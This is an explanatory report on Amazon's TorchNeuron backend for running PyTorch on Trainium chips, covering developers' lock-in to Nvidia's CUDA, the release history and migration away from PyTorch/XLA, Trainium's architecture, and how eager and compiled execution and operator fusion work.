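# TorchNeuron and developers' dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software

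## What ties AI developers to Nvidia's CUDA?

TorchNeuron is free, open-source software from Amazon that lets PyTorch programs run on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. PyTorch is the most widely used framework for building AI models. Amazon released TorchNeuron as a public beta in October 2026. Most PyTorch programs run on chips from the US company Nvidia through its software platform, CUDA, which runs only on Nvidia hardware. A developer who wants to switch to other chips therefore faces extra work, risk and lost performance, a problem economists call lock-in. How much TorchNeuron can reduce these burdens depends on which parts of the software cause them.

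### From a line of Python to an Nvidia chip

An AI model is, computationally, a long series of calculations on arrays of numbers, mostly multiplications of large matrices. A graphics processing unit (GPU) suits this work because it performs the same calculation on thousands of numbers at once. Nvidia first became known for its video game GPUs, and Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, describes how the same technology became the basis of the data centres that train and run AI models. The broader term "AI accelerator" means any chip that speeds up such work. It includes GPUs, which Dilmegani, in *Top 30+ AI Chip Makers*, describes as programmable parallel processors. It also includes chips designed for AI from the start, such as Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium.

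A GPU runs small programs called kernels, which do things like add two arrays or multiply two matrices. Programmers write kernels in a human-readable language, and a compiler translates them into the machine code that a particular chip can run. CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, supplies the language (an extension of C++), the compiler, a large collection of finished kernels and debugging tools. Su Lian Jye, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Koh that this ready-made software spares developers from coding complex functions from scratch.

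Few AI developers write kernels, however. They write Python code that calls PyTorch, which passes the work to the chip. PyTorch's basic computations, such as multiplying matrices or adding two arrays, are called operators. A model is a few hundred or a few thousand operators in a certain order. PyTorch calls its arrays tensors, and every tensor has a label for the device that holds it. The label is "cpu" for the ordinary processor and "cuda" for an Nvidia GPU.

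The line `c = a @ b` multiplies two matrices. If `a` and `b` are on an Nvidia GPU, the Python call goes to PyTorch's dispatcher, which holds the available implementations of each operator. The dispatcher checks the device label, finds "cuda" and selects the CUDA implementation. For a matrix multiplication, that implementation calls one of Nvidia's libraries, which picks a kernel suited to the size of the matrices and the number format. For a simpler operator, PyTorch launches a CUDA kernel of its own. The GPU then runs the kernel and keeps the result in its memory. Jifeng Wu (2026), in *PyTorch + CUDA vs. XLA + TPU*, draws the same path in four steps, from PyTorch operator to dispatcher to CUDA kernel or library to GPU. The line contains no reference to Nvidia, and if the tensors had a different device label, the dispatcher would select a different implementation. A backend is the software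 that supplies a full set of these implementations for one kind of chip.

By default, PyTorch uses eager execution, issuing each operator as soon as the Python code reaches it. Developers like this because they can inspect any intermediate result, but every operator adds some overhead and the chip gets no information about the operators that come next.

In compiled execution, the developer applies `torch.compile`, which gathers many operators into one graph and passes it to a compiler that can merge and reorder them for speed. The compiled code is valid only under certain conditions, so PyTorch checks them at each call and may recompile when, for instance, an input has a new shape.

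### How much of AI runs on PyTorch and Nvidia

A backend for PyTorch is worth building because PyTorch is widely used, but the available figures on its use are old and loosely defined. A text on Longterm Wiki says PyTorch is used for 63% of "training models", a figure it traces to PyTorch's own 2024 review, and for 70% of AI research implementations, meaning the code researchers use to carry out their methods. Both figures appear to count models or projects rather than computing time, so a student's experiment may count as much as a leading laboratory's largest training run. *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Simpson, 2026) goes further and calls PyTorch the place where AI research happens, but it is a launch post on PyTorch's own website. It seems safe to say that most AI developers use PyTorch. It is less clear how much of the world's AI computing runs through it, particularly as Google has a strong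 alternative in its JAX framework.

Estimates of Nvidia's share range from about 60% to about 90%, and much of the difference is probably due to what people count. 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, gives the highest figure, about 90% of the market for AI accelerators. Koh cites unnamed industry estimates of around 80% for high-end data-centre chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates just over 60% of total AI computing power in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a short summary of its work, with Google and Amazon making up most of the rest. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) also puts Nvidia's share at about three-fifths.

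The Epoch AI figure is the most useful of these because its method is public. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database covers the largest chip designers and converts each chip into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can perform at its peak. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as 2.3 H100s. The database includes chips that Google and Amazon use in their own data centres, which a count of chips on the open market would largely exclude. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. All of these numbers are estimates, with a typical range of about a factor of two for individual chips, and Epoch AI has least confidence in those for Trainium.

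China is a special case because US export controls keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of the country. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that Nvidia shipped 55% of the roughly four million accelerator cards that went to Chinese buyers in 2025. Many of those buyers switched to other chips because they had to. Their example shows that developers can leave CUDA under pressure, but it is weak evidence of what they would do with a free choice.

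Nvidia's market share is also a poor measure of lock-in, because buyers choose Nvidia for the speed of its chips and its ability to deliver them. 虎嗅网 points to its long-standing hold on advanced production capacity at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Nvidia gives most of CUDA away and makes its money on the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts its 2024 revenue from software and cloud services at about $2 billion, against roughly $100 billion for its data-centre computing business as a whole. By 虎嗅网's figures, Nvidia charges around $30,000 for a high-end accelerator and has a profit margin of 75%, some 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's. Part of that margin comes from customers paying to avoid the work of moving away from CUDA.

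Chips already bought tie developers to Nvidia less than one might expect. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, around 70% of capacity at any time is less than a year old, so buyers repeatedly choose a supplier, while their software carries over from one purchase to the next.

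### What it costs to leave, layer by layer

The layer nearest the developer is the model's code. A typical program contains a line such as `model.to("cuda")`, which moves the model into the GPU's memory, and perhaps a few calls that check how much GPU memory is free or wait for the GPU to finish. The rest of the program calls operators, and PyTorch already handles how they reach the chip. A new backend can therefore run most of the program once the developer changes the device name. *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, describes how developers using TorchNeuron write "neuron" in place of "cuda" to run standard PyTorch code on Trainium. To leave CUDA at this level, developers have to search the code, make some edits and test that the results agree.

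When a firm's engineers write only PyTorch, most of its codebase never refers to CUDA, and the firm is tied to Nvidia through software that other people wrote. Koh writes that a firm building AI products on CUDA will have its entire codebase tied to Nvidia. This common description is fair for firms that program GPUs directly, but it overstates the lock-in for firms that write only PyTorch.

Even so, ordinary model code can depend on Nvidia hardware without referring to it explicitly. Wu notes that PyTorch code tends to be changeable and dynamic. This works well on an Nvidia GPU because it can run one operator after another. Chips that rely on compiling large graphs in advance work better with fixed shapes and predictable paths. PyTorch's *Dynamo Core Concepts* (2025) gives the example of a function that does some arithmetic, saves the intermediate result to a file and then does more arithmetic.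 `torch.compile` cannot trace the saving step, so it compiles the code before and after it as two separate graphs and runs the step itself in ordinary Python. This loses some speed on a GPU. The penalty can be larger on a chip that depends more on compilation, and removing it means rewriting correct code.

Model code relies on Nvidia's libraries. cuBLAS does matrix arithmetic, cuDNN provides the standard building blocks of neural networks, and NCCL handles communication between chips when a model trains on more than one. Usually, each GPU calculates from its share of the data how the model should change. The GPUs must then add up their results and share the total before any of them can take the next step, so a slow exchange leaves expensive chips idle. According to Wu, kernels and libraries of this kind are often the main factor in the performance of PyTorch on Nvidia hardware.

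PyTorch makes the calls to cuBLAS, so a developer who leaves Nvidia does not have to replace them. The maker of the new chip, however, must supply a fast implementation of every operator that customers use, in every common size and number format, as well as its own counterpart to NCCL. A missing operator can stop a developer's program altogether, and a slow one raises the cost of running it, because cloud companies rent out chips by the hour.

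Hand-written kernels are harder to move to another chip. When the standard libraries are too slow for a new idea, specialists write a kernel in CUDA, often combining several operators in a single pass to avoid moving data to and from memory between them. They fit it to the memory sizes and arithmetic units of a particular Nvidia GPU. PyTorch can call such a kernel, but a backend for another chip cannot run it, so changing the device name is not enough. Someone has to rewrite the kernel for the new hardware or find a substitute, and then tune it again. Frontier's *AWS TorchNeuron Opens PyTorch to Trainium. NVIDIA’s Hardest Lock-In Survives* (2026) lists CUDA-specific kernels among the factors that still determine whether a company can switch. A team that uses standard operators avoids this work, but one that has built its advantage on custom code needs months of scarce expertise.

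Many firms that have never written such kernels still depend on them through the libraries they use to train models and serve them to customers. Three of the best known are vLLM, which runs trained language models for many users at once, DeepSpeed, which spreads training over many chips, and Ray, which distributes work across machines. The non-profit PyTorch Foundation now hosts all three, along with PyTorch itself. Their developers have generally worked on Nvidia GPUs first, so new features tend to reach other chips later. A firm that leaves Nvidia may have to wait for a feature, use an older version or be the first to encounter a bug.

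Testing is a large part of CUDA's advantage. Luca Antiga, who chairs PyTorch's technical council, wrote in the PyTorch Foundation's annual review (2026) that PyTorch's automated tests cost more than $1.5 million a month to run. Meta and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, pay the most, followed by Nvidia, AMD and others, so Amazon was already a main funder of PyTorch's upkeep before it released TorchNeuron. PyTorch's core code includes support for CUDA and for AMD's rival platform, ROCm. Makers of other accelerators add support through separate code, with guidance from a working group that the council set up, and must update that code as the core changes.

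Developers also rely on Nvidia's tools for finding out what went wrong in a program. A profiler records how long each kernel took and when the chip was idle, and a debugger lets a programmer stop a kernel and examine its data. Nvidia has offered both for many years. Amazon has equivalents, and Wu lists a profiler, a live monitor and a low-level debugger among the programs on a machine with Amazon's chips. Switching tools mostly takes time, because an engineer who can read an Nvidia profile at a glance has to learn what a healthy one looks like on a chip with a different design. Until then, every slow program takes longer to fix.

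Skills and trust are the least tangible part of the dependence on CUDA and possibly the most durable. Since 2007 a generation of engineers has learned GPU programming through CUDA, and they can find answers to most of its error messages online. Koh notes that Nvidia's support for open-source developers has built a large base of users who know its tools. A manager who picks Nvidia can hire experienced people and roughly predict what will fail. Picking a newer platform means training staff and accepting the risk that a long training run will break in a way nobody has seen before. Engineers gain that experience only by using the new chips for serious work, so no backend can supply it.

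Few companies stop using Nvidia entirely. Erlichman, in *Inside the lab where Amazon is taking on Nvidia*, calls CUDA the default for AI development worldwide and reports that most companies using Trainium also buy plenty of Nvidia chips and will continue to for years. Using both suppliers brings the recurring expense of testing code on both kinds of chip and employing people who understand each.

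## What did Amazon release in October 2026, and what did it replace?

Amazon first showed TorchNeuron on 2 December 2025 at re:Invent, the annual conference of its cloud division, AWS. AWS (2025) called it an open-source backend, but it was in private preview, and customers had to ask their AWS account team for access. Later that month, Amazon included TorchNeuron in version 2.27.0 of Neuron, the software kit for its AI chips, though AWS (2025) still labelled it a private beta.

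On 19 October 2026, AWS released Neuron 2.33.0, which included TorchNeuron as a public beta, a test version open to anyone. The next day, at the PyTorch Conference in San Jose, it published TorchNeuron's source code on GitHub, a site for sharing code. *Amazon open-sources TorchNeuron to bridge PyTorch, AWS Trainium* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the code is under the Apache 2.0 licence. This licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, including in commercial products.

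TorchNeuron runs on Trainium2 and Trainium3, which AWS rents out in servers called Trn2 and Trn3. It does not run on the first Trainium chip (Trn1) or on Inferentia2 (Inf2), an Amazon chip for running trained models. In its release notes, AWS (2026) lists PyTorch 2.13 and 2.14 as supported, with Python 3.12 to 3.14. According to *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개*, the standalone package works only on the Ubuntu 26.04 operating system. The package of the same name in Python's public index is an empty placeholder, so developers have to point their installer to Amazon's repository.

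### What Amazon claims

Amazon's main claim, quoted in *Amazon targets Trainium gains with new TorchNeuron developer tool* (Woollacott, 2026), is that existing PyTorch code runs on Trainium "with a single configuration change and no rewrite". The company says developers who moved to a new chip previously had to rewrite and retest code that had taken months to get right. Simpson's launch post includes a short training program in which `.to('neuron')` is the only change. Programs that use `torch.accelerator`, PyTorch's own set of device-neutral commands, need no change. The post's second example has one more new line because a program that uses `torch.compile` must also name Neuron as its compiler backend. The claim is therefore exact for Amazon's simplest example, but only tests on real programs can establish how far it holds beyond that.

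AWS has made a similar promise before. When it launched the first Trainium servers in 2022, it said developers could get started with Neuron "with minimal code changes", according to insideHPC's *AWS Announces GA of EC2 Trn1 Instances for ML Model Training* (2022). At the time, Neuron required commands that no Nvidia program contains, so changes described as "minimal" can still take a fair amount of work.

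Amazon also says its engineers ran the same training script on Trainium and on a conventional chip, and that the model learned the same things at the same rate on both. Woollacott doesn't name the model or the other chip. "Rate" probably means progress per training step, since the test was meant to show that the results agree. If so, the test is evidence that Trainium did the arithmetic correctly for one script, but it doesn't show how fast Trainium is.

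Amazon says 85% of AI researchers and developers write their code in PyTorch, but it gave no source in the statement that Woollacott quotes. The older figures from Longterm Wiki are lower, but they count pieces of work rather than people. The exact number matters little, because all of these figures are above half.

More than 30 early customers were using TorchNeuron when Amazon announced the public beta, according to Radar Digital's *Amazon TorchNeuron enables running PyTorch on Trainium chips* (2026). *AWS, 파이토치 AI 코드 그대로 돌린다⋯'토치뉴런' 공개* (최, 2026) names two of them, the voice AI company Cartesia and the Lieber Institute, which studies brain development. Others work in robotics, video, self-driving cars, drug discovery and finance. The number is weak evidence of adoption, because an early customer could be a team with one trial project or a company that runs its whole product on Trainium.

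### Which parts are open source, and what is free

TorchNeuron is one layer of a larger software stack, and Amazon has open-sourced only some of the other layers. AWS's *Neuron Open Source Repositories and Contribution* lists the code that outsiders can read and contribute to. The list includes the TorchNeuron backend, a library of ready-made Trainium kernels, plug-ins for the model-serving software vLLM, and a Trainium version of TorchTitan, PyTorch's library for large-scale training.

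The open-source status of the Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI), Amazon's Python-based language for writing Trainium kernels by hand, is less clear. In December 2025 AWS announced that it was releasing the NKI compiler under Apache 2.0, but it kept the source code in private preview. An earlier version of the AWS list included a repository for the NKI language, but the current one does not. Yet on its Neuron product page, AWS describes both the NKI compiler and the kernel driver, through which the operating system controls the chip, as fully open source. The driver is not on the repository list either. Anyone who needs the source code for the compiler or driver may want to check that they can get it.

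Two important parts appear in neither place: the graph compiler, which turns PyTorch's operations into an executable file for the chip, and the runtime, which loads and runs that file. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, had described a plan in two phases. The first covers the PyTorch backend, the NKI compiler and the libraries for kernels and communication. The second covers the graph compiler and Amazon's software for Google's JAX framework. An outside developer can currently fix a mistake in how TorchNeuron handles a PyTorch operator, but has to report a mistake in the graph compiler to Amazon and wait, or find a way around it.

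The software is free, but customers rent the chip it runs on. insideHPC reported in 2022 that AWS charged customers for the computing they used on its first Trainium servers, with no upfront fee or minimum commitment. Nvidia also gives away most of CUDA, so the price of the software hardly distinguishes the two. AWS's *What is TorchNeuron?* describes a mode that compiles a model on a computer without a Trainium chip. Developers can use this to check whether the compiler accepts a model before they pay for a chip, but not whether the results are right or how fast the model runs.

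### The two earlier packages

TorchNeuron is Amazon's third attempt at running PyTorch on its own chips. The first, `torch-neuron`, came out in December 2019 with the original Inferentia chip and handled only inference, the running of trained models. The developer passed an example input through the model, the software traced the operators the model used, and a compiler turned the whole trace into a file for the chip. In its history of these packages, AWS gives image-recognition models such as ResNet and language models such as BERT as typical uses. These models do much the same calculation every time, so compiling them once in advance worked well.

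Training needed a different approach, because the software must also calculate how to adjust the model after each batch of data. In 2022 Amazon released `torch-neuronx`, which supported both training and inference. It relied on XLA, a compiler started at Google that turns a whole graph of operations into code for a given chip. Google also used PyTorch/XLA, the software that connects PyTorch to XLA, to run PyTorch on its TPUs.

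When Python runs a line such as `c = a @ b`, PyTorch/XLA records the multiplication instead of performing it immediately. It works out the shape of the result and returns an empty placeholder for `c`. If the next line is `d = c + 1`, it records an addition that depends on the multiplication. It keeps recording through the entire training step, from the model's prediction to the update of its parameters.

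At the end of the step, the developer's code calls a command known as the step marker. PyTorch/XLA then closes the graph and checks whether it has already compiled an identical one. On the first step, it hasn't, so it passes the graph to the compiler, which on Trainium produces an executable file called a NEFF. The chip runs this file, and the placeholders receive their values. In the next step, Python records all the operations again. If the new graph matches the old one, PyTorch/XLA skips compilation and the chip runs the stored file.

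This suits a chip that depends on compilation, because the compiler receives the whole step at once, but it suits researchers much less. SemiAnalysis attributes PyTorch's victory over Google's TensorFlow framework mainly to eager mode and the easy inspection it allows. Code for PyTorch/XLA looks like eager code but behaves differently. Adding a `print` to inspect a value forces the software to compile and run everything recorded up to that point, which can take minutes on a large model. Some errors appear only when the graph compiles or runs, far from the line that caused them. Inputs of a new length usually produce a new graph, which means another wait for compilation.

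PyTorch/XLA also required its own device name, step markers and other special commands. A team that used both Nvidia and Amazon chips therefore had to maintain separate code paths. AWS now promotes TorchNeuron as not needing these commands.

In 2024 Business Insider reported on internal Amazon documents that cited "compatibility gaps" with Nvidia's software as one reason customers were slow to adopt Amazon's AI chips. The documents date from the time of the XLA-based package, so they describe the problem that Amazon built TorchNeuron to solve. The largest users had worked around this problem with custom software. According to SemiAnalysis, the AI company Anthropic ran its models on Trainium with a custom inference engine and its own kernels written in NKI, and Amazon's model-hosting service, Bedrock, used a private version of vLLM. Few other companies have the engineers to do this, and those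 that don't have the most to gain from a standard PyTorch backend.

### The end of the XLA path

Amazon is withdrawing PyTorch/XLA in stages, and the timing has been awkward for its customers.

| Neuron version | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | Notice of 20 May 2026 | PyTorch/XLA support for training on Trainium ended |
| 2.31 | 7 July 2026 | PyTorch/XLA inference on Inf2 and Trn1 went into maintenance mode |
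| 2.33 | 19 October 2026 | TorchNeuron became public, for Trn2 and Trn3 only |
| 2.34 | Next release | PyTorch/XLA inference on Trn2 and Trn3 ends |

The replacement arrived later than Amazon had planned. In December 2025, AWS intended to switch to native PyTorch with Neuron 2.28 and PyTorch 2.10. In a later notice, it moved the end of XLA training to Neuron 2.29. In *Neuron no longer supports PyTorch/XLA for training starting with Neuron 2.30* (2026), AWS was targeting Neuron 2.31 with PyTorch 2.12 for the replacement. The public version came two releases later, with PyTorch 2.13 and 2.14.

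AWS ended support for the old training path before publicly releasing the new one. From May to October 2026, customers who wanted to train PyTorch models on a current version of Neuron had to apply for the private beta. Others could stay on an older version of Neuron with PyTorch 2.9. Companies deciding whether to rely on Trainium therefore have reason to be cautious about Amazon's published schedules.

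Customers who run trained models on Trn2 and Trn3 have little time left, because Neuron version 2.34 would arrive in December 2026 at the recent pace of releases. The last two gaps between releases were six and nine weeks.

TorchNeuron has kept the package name `torch-neuronx`, so an ordinary upgrade can unexpectedly move users to the new backend. The name refers to the XLA software up to PyTorch 2.9 and to the new backend from 2.13. Training teams have to change the device name from "xla" to "neuron", remove the XLA commands and replace NeuronX Distributed, Amazon's library for spreading training over many chips, with PyTorch's standard tools. Hugging Face, which maintains some of the most popular model libraries, now advises Trainium users to call those libraries directly and stop using Optimum Neuron, the version it had adapted for Amazon's chips.

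Teams that serve models to users have to move from Amazon's NeuronX Distributed Inference library to the vLLM plug-in. AWS launched it in July 2026 with support for two model families, GPT-OSS and Qwen3-VL, and has since added others. A team whose model is not supported can compile it through TorchNeuron but must build the rest of the serving software itself.

Other changes in Neuron 2.33.0 create more work for developers. AWS dropped support for Amazon Linux 2, an older operating system, and changed how programmers write certain loops in NKI kernels. It also changed the default number format in a library kernel for 8-bit matrix multiplication. This alters the kernel's results without raising an error, so teams that use it have to set the old format explicitly or check their models again.

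Customers with workloads on the older chips cannot move to TorchNeuron without renting newer ones. According to AWS's *Torch/XLA support for Inference on Inf2 and Trn1 instances* (2026), inference on those instances will receive only critical security and bug fixes, on PyTorch 2.9. Current Neuron versions no longer support training on Trn1 through PyTorch/XLA, and TorchNeuron does not run on that chip. Amazon's earliest Trainium customers therefore have more code to rewrite than the Nvidia users the release is meant to attract.

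## How does TorchNeuron run PyTorch code on a Trainium chip?

Two properties of Trainium explain most of TorchNeuron's design. The chip runs programs compiled for arrays of fixed sizes, and it calculates much faster than it can fetch numbers from its main memory. Both properties favour large, unchanging programs, but PyTorch developers are used to running their code one line at a time and changing it often.

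### Inside the chip

A Trainium chip contains eight processing units called NeuronCores. They share a main memory, which holds the model's parameters, its input data and the results of each operator. AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture Guide for NKI* gives the size of this memory as 96 GiB, and AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI* gives 144 GiB for the newer chip. (A GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes and a MiB about 1.05 million.)

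Before a core can calculate on numbers in main memory, copying engines must move them into the core's working memory, SBUF, which holds 28 MiB on Trainium2 and 32 MiB on Trainium3. Another on-chip memory, the 2 MiB PSUM, collects the results of matrix multiplications. The copying engines work while the core calculates, so a well-planned program fetches its next data in advance.

Each core also has several specialised engines. The Tensor Engine multiplies matrices on a grid of 128 by 128 processing elements. The Vector Engine handles calculations that combine several numbers, such as adding two arrays or summing a row. The Scalar Engine applies a function, such as a square root, to one number at a time. The core's eight small general-purpose processors handle operations that don't suit any of these engines.

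Before the program starts, the compiler plans which engine does each piece of work, when data moves, and where in SBUF it goes. To do this, it needs the size of every array. AWS's *NCC_EMOD025*, the help page for one of the compiler's error messages, explains that the compiler rejects any dimension that can vary, even one with a known upper limit.

### How Trainium becomes a PyTorch device

PyTorch's dispatcher has a reserved slot, PrivateUse1, for chips that PyTorch does not itself support. TorchNeuron uses this slot, names it "neuron" and registers its implementations of PyTorch's operators there. The dispatcher then sends work on a "neuron" tensor to TorchNeuron, just as it sends work on a "cuda" tensor to Nvidia's software. *Pluggable PyTorch LLM Inference Architecture with vLLM and AWS Neuron Backends* (Biran, 2026) lists the new device beside CUDA, Intel's XPU and Apple's MPS. Because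 the slot is an official part of PyTorch, Amazon does not have to maintain a modified copy of the framework.

AWS checks its operators against PyTorch's test suites and publishes the results with each release. The tests cover the forward pass, in which a model makes its prediction, and the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters.

On a machine with Trainium chips, the ordinary line `import torch` also loads TorchNeuron. A short training program then looks like this:

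```python
net = TextModel().to("neuron")
opt = torch.optim.AdamW(net.parameters(), lr=1e-4)

for inputs, labels in loader:
    inputs = inputs.to("neuron")
    labels = labels.to("neuron")
    loss = loss_function(net(inputs), labels)
    loss.backward()
    opt.step()
    opt.zero_grad()
```

The first line copies the model's parameters into Trainium's main memory. `net(inputs)` runs the forward pass, `loss.backward()` runs the backward pass, and `opt.step()` updates the parameters. All three issue operators, which the dispatcher sends to TorchNeuron.

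In the launch post on PyTorch's website, Nafea Bshara and colleagues mark the first line of a similar loop as the only change. Their loop leaves out the two lines needed to move each batch of data to the chip. An Nvidia program normally has the same lines with "cuda" in them, so the developer makes the same small edit in three places instead of one.

A developer can avoid even these edits by having the program detect which chip is present. The call `torch.accelerator.current_accelerator()` returns "cuda" on an Nvidia machine and "neuron" on a Trainium machine. If the program stores the result in a variable called `device` and uses `.to(device)` throughout, it runs on both machines without changes.

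### Eager mode

In eager mode, the line `c = a @ b` goes through PyTorch's dispatcher, as it does on an Nvidia GPU. On the GPU, Nvidia's libraries then supply a finished kernel, but TorchNeuron usually has to build the program for the operation first.

TorchNeuron translates the multiplication into StableHLO, a standard, chip-independent format for describing array calculations. Amazon's compiler turns the StableHLO into a NEFF, the executable file for Trainium. TorchNeuron places the NEFF in a queue and returns control to Python, which can issue the next operator while the chip is still busy. Amazon's runtime software then loads the NEFF and runs it on one or more NeuronCores.

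An operator is compiled only the first time it runs on inputs with a new shape. After that, TorchNeuron takes the NEFF from a cache. Multiplying two 4096 by 4096 matrices therefore needs one NEFF, and multiplying a 4096 by 4096 matrix by a 4096 by 2048 one needs another. The layers of a language model with 32 identical layers should be able to share one set of NEFFs, because they all run the same operators on the same shapes. The first pass through a new model is slow, but later passes avoid that delay as long as the shapes stay the same.

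Unlike the older XLA-based package, TorchNeuron does not wait for a step marker, so Python's `if` statements and breakpoints work normally. When the developer prints a tensor, TorchNeuron waits for the chip to reach that point and copies the values to the ordinary processor. If an operator has no Trainium implementation, it runs on the ordinary processor and PyTorch gives a warning.

### Why separate operators waste time

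The expression `gelu(x @ W + b)`, a common step in language models, shows a drawback of eager mode. It multiplies the data `x` by the weights `W`, adds a row of numbers `b`, and applies GELU, a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not measured.

Suppose `x` and `W` are both 4096 by 4096 matrices in bfloat16, a format that takes two bytes per value. Each matrix has about 16.8 million values and takes up 32 MiB, as does the result of each step. If the three operators run as separate programs, each one writes its result to main memory and the next one reads it back.

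| Operator | Reads from the previous step | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply `x` by `W` | none | 32 MiB |
| Add `b` | 32 MiB | 32 MiB |
| Apply GELU | 32 MiB | 32 MiB |
| Total | 64 MiB | 96 MiB |

Altogether, 160 MiB of intermediate results and output passes through main memory, but the rest of the model uses only the last 32 MiB.

A compiler that processes all three operators together can merge, or fuse, them into one program. The full product of `x` and `W` takes up 32 MiB, which is more than the 28 MiB of working memory (SBUF) in a Trainium2 core. On Trainium3, the product would fit but leave no room in SBUF for anything else. The program therefore has to work on one piece of the output at a time.

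One possible plan divides the output into 256 tiles of 128 rows by 512 columns. For each tile, the Tensor Engine does 32 small multiplications and adds up their results in PSUM, where the tile takes 256 KiB at 32-bit precision, an eighth of PSUM's capacity. The Vector Engine then adds the matching part of `b`, the Scalar Engine applies GELU, and a copying engine writes the finished tile to main memory. Intermediate results stay in the core, so the whole calculation writes only the 32 MiB of finished output.

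Both versions must also read `x` and `W`, which adds at least 64 MiB of traffic, and more if the core has to fetch some parts twice. The fivefold saving applies only to the intermediate results and output. With the inputs included, fusion cuts the minimum traffic from 224 MiB to 96 MiB.

The effect on running time is even smaller, because the multiplication also takes time. In its comparison of the two chips, AWS lists Trainium2's peak speed as 667 trillion 16-bit operations per second and its memory bandwidth as 2.9 terabytes per second. At those rates, with the work spread over the whole chip, the multiplication takes about 206 microseconds and the avoidable 128 MiB of traffic takes about 46, so fusion would save a little under a fifth of the total time.

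Trainium3 is barely faster at 16-bit arithmetic, but its higher bandwidth would cut the time spent on avoidable traffic to about 27 microseconds. If the developer switched the inputs of the multiplication to an 8-bit format, Trainium3 could finish it in about 55 microseconds. The avoidable traffic would then take up a third of the total time, because its 27 microseconds would stay the same while the calculation got faster.

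Even with fusion, the compiler may still send a result back to main memory between operators in ordinary PyTorch code, according to Biran's slides. AWS's *Component Release Notes for Neuron Graph Compiler* (2026) describes a change that keeps certain 8-bit weights and results on the Trainium3 chip instead of sending them through main memory. The change reduced the running time of one training workload by a factor of about seven. AWS chose that workload to showcase the change, so most models will gain less.

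Running many small operators also adds delay outside the chip, since Python and PyTorch take time to issue each one. Slides from an Open Source Summit talk show a GPU profile in which seven small kernels ran for only 2 to 7 microseconds each. The GPU was calculating for just 2.2% of the time and spent much of the rest waiting for the CPU. The speaker used the profile to argue for compilation, so it is probably an extreme case, but the same delay can occur on any chip that receives operators one by one.

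### Fusing operators without leaving eager mode

Amazon designed Adaptive Eager Execution to recover some of this loss while the developer keeps working in eager mode. Python often runs ahead of the chip, so several operators may be waiting in the queue at once. TorchNeuron fuses those it can and runs each fused group as a single call, in the original order.

In the GELU example, TorchNeuron might find all three operators in the queue and fuse them. But if the developer prints the result of the multiplication before adding `b`, TorchNeuron must compute that result immediately, so it can't fuse the multiplication with the later operators. Adding a `print` to find out why a program is slow can therefore change how the program runs.

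Fusion can also change the results slightly. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers. Suppose one entry of `x @ W` is exactly 257 and the matching entry of `b` is 1. When the operators run separately, the first rounds 257 to 256 to store it. The second adds 1, gets 257 and again rounds it to 256. A fused program can keep the 257 at higher precision, add 1 and store the correct answer, 258. Differences of this size are normal in 16-bit arithmetic, so a team comparing Trainium's output with a GPU's needs tests that allow for them.

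Amazon leaves Adaptive Eager Execution off by default, perhaps because of these differences. To use it, developers have to set `TORCH_NEURONX_ENABLE_CONCATENATION=1` before they start the program. Bshara and colleagues advertise the faster eager mode in the launch post, but a developer who only changes the device name doesn't get it.

### What `torch.compile` does on Trainium

With `torch.compile(net, backend="neuron")`, the developer no longer depends on what happens to be in the queue. TorchNeuron receives a graph of many operators and produces one NEFF from it, in four stages:

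1. **Capture.** TorchDynamo, a part of PyTorch, reads the low-level instructions that Python makes from the developer's code. It collects the PyTorch operators it finds into a graph.
2. **Differentiation.** AOT Autograd, also part of PyTorch, produces separate graphs for the forward pass and the backward pass.
3. **Translation.** TorchNeuron converts the graphs into StableHLO. They can include kernels that a programmer has written by hand in NKI.
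4. **Compilation.** Amazon's graph compiler, `neuronx-cc`, fits the calculation to Trainium's engines and memories and writes a NEFF for each graph.

On an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch's compiler, TorchInductor, normally compiles the code after the differentiation stage. Trainium benefits when PyTorch's developers improve the capture of Python code, but TorchNeuron does not use TorchInductor, so Amazon has to match any improvement to that compiler.

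AWS recommends eager mode for debugging and experiments, and `torch.compile` for production, where a model runs often enough to make up for the time spent compiling it. Developers can also compile only the most compute-intensive part of a model and leave the rest in eager mode.

When TorchDynamo reaches code it can't trace, it splits the model into separate graphs. Each split is called a graph break. According to PyTorch, common causes include `if` statements that depend on the data, many of Python's built-in functions, and functions written in C.

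Suppose that, after the addition in the GELU example, the developer inserts a line that checks whether any value exceeds 1,000. Python needs the actual values to decide what to do next, so TorchDynamo breaks the graph there. The program before the break writes 32 MiB to main memory, and the program after it reads that data back and writes another 32 MiB. This raises the traffic in intermediate results and output from 32 MiB to 96 MiB. The output is still correct, so such breaks are easy to miss. With the setting `fullgraph=True`, which AWS recommends for best performance, PyTorch reports an error instead of breaking the graph.

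### Keeping compiled programs

Compiling a large model takes long enough to affect how people work. AWS's *Compilation Cache*, a page about its vLLM plug-in, says a large graph can take more than several minutes to compile. Hugging Face's *AWS Trainium & Inferentia documentation* says large models take 30 to 60 minutes to compile on an earlier version of Amazon's software, while downloading an already compiled copy takes seconds.

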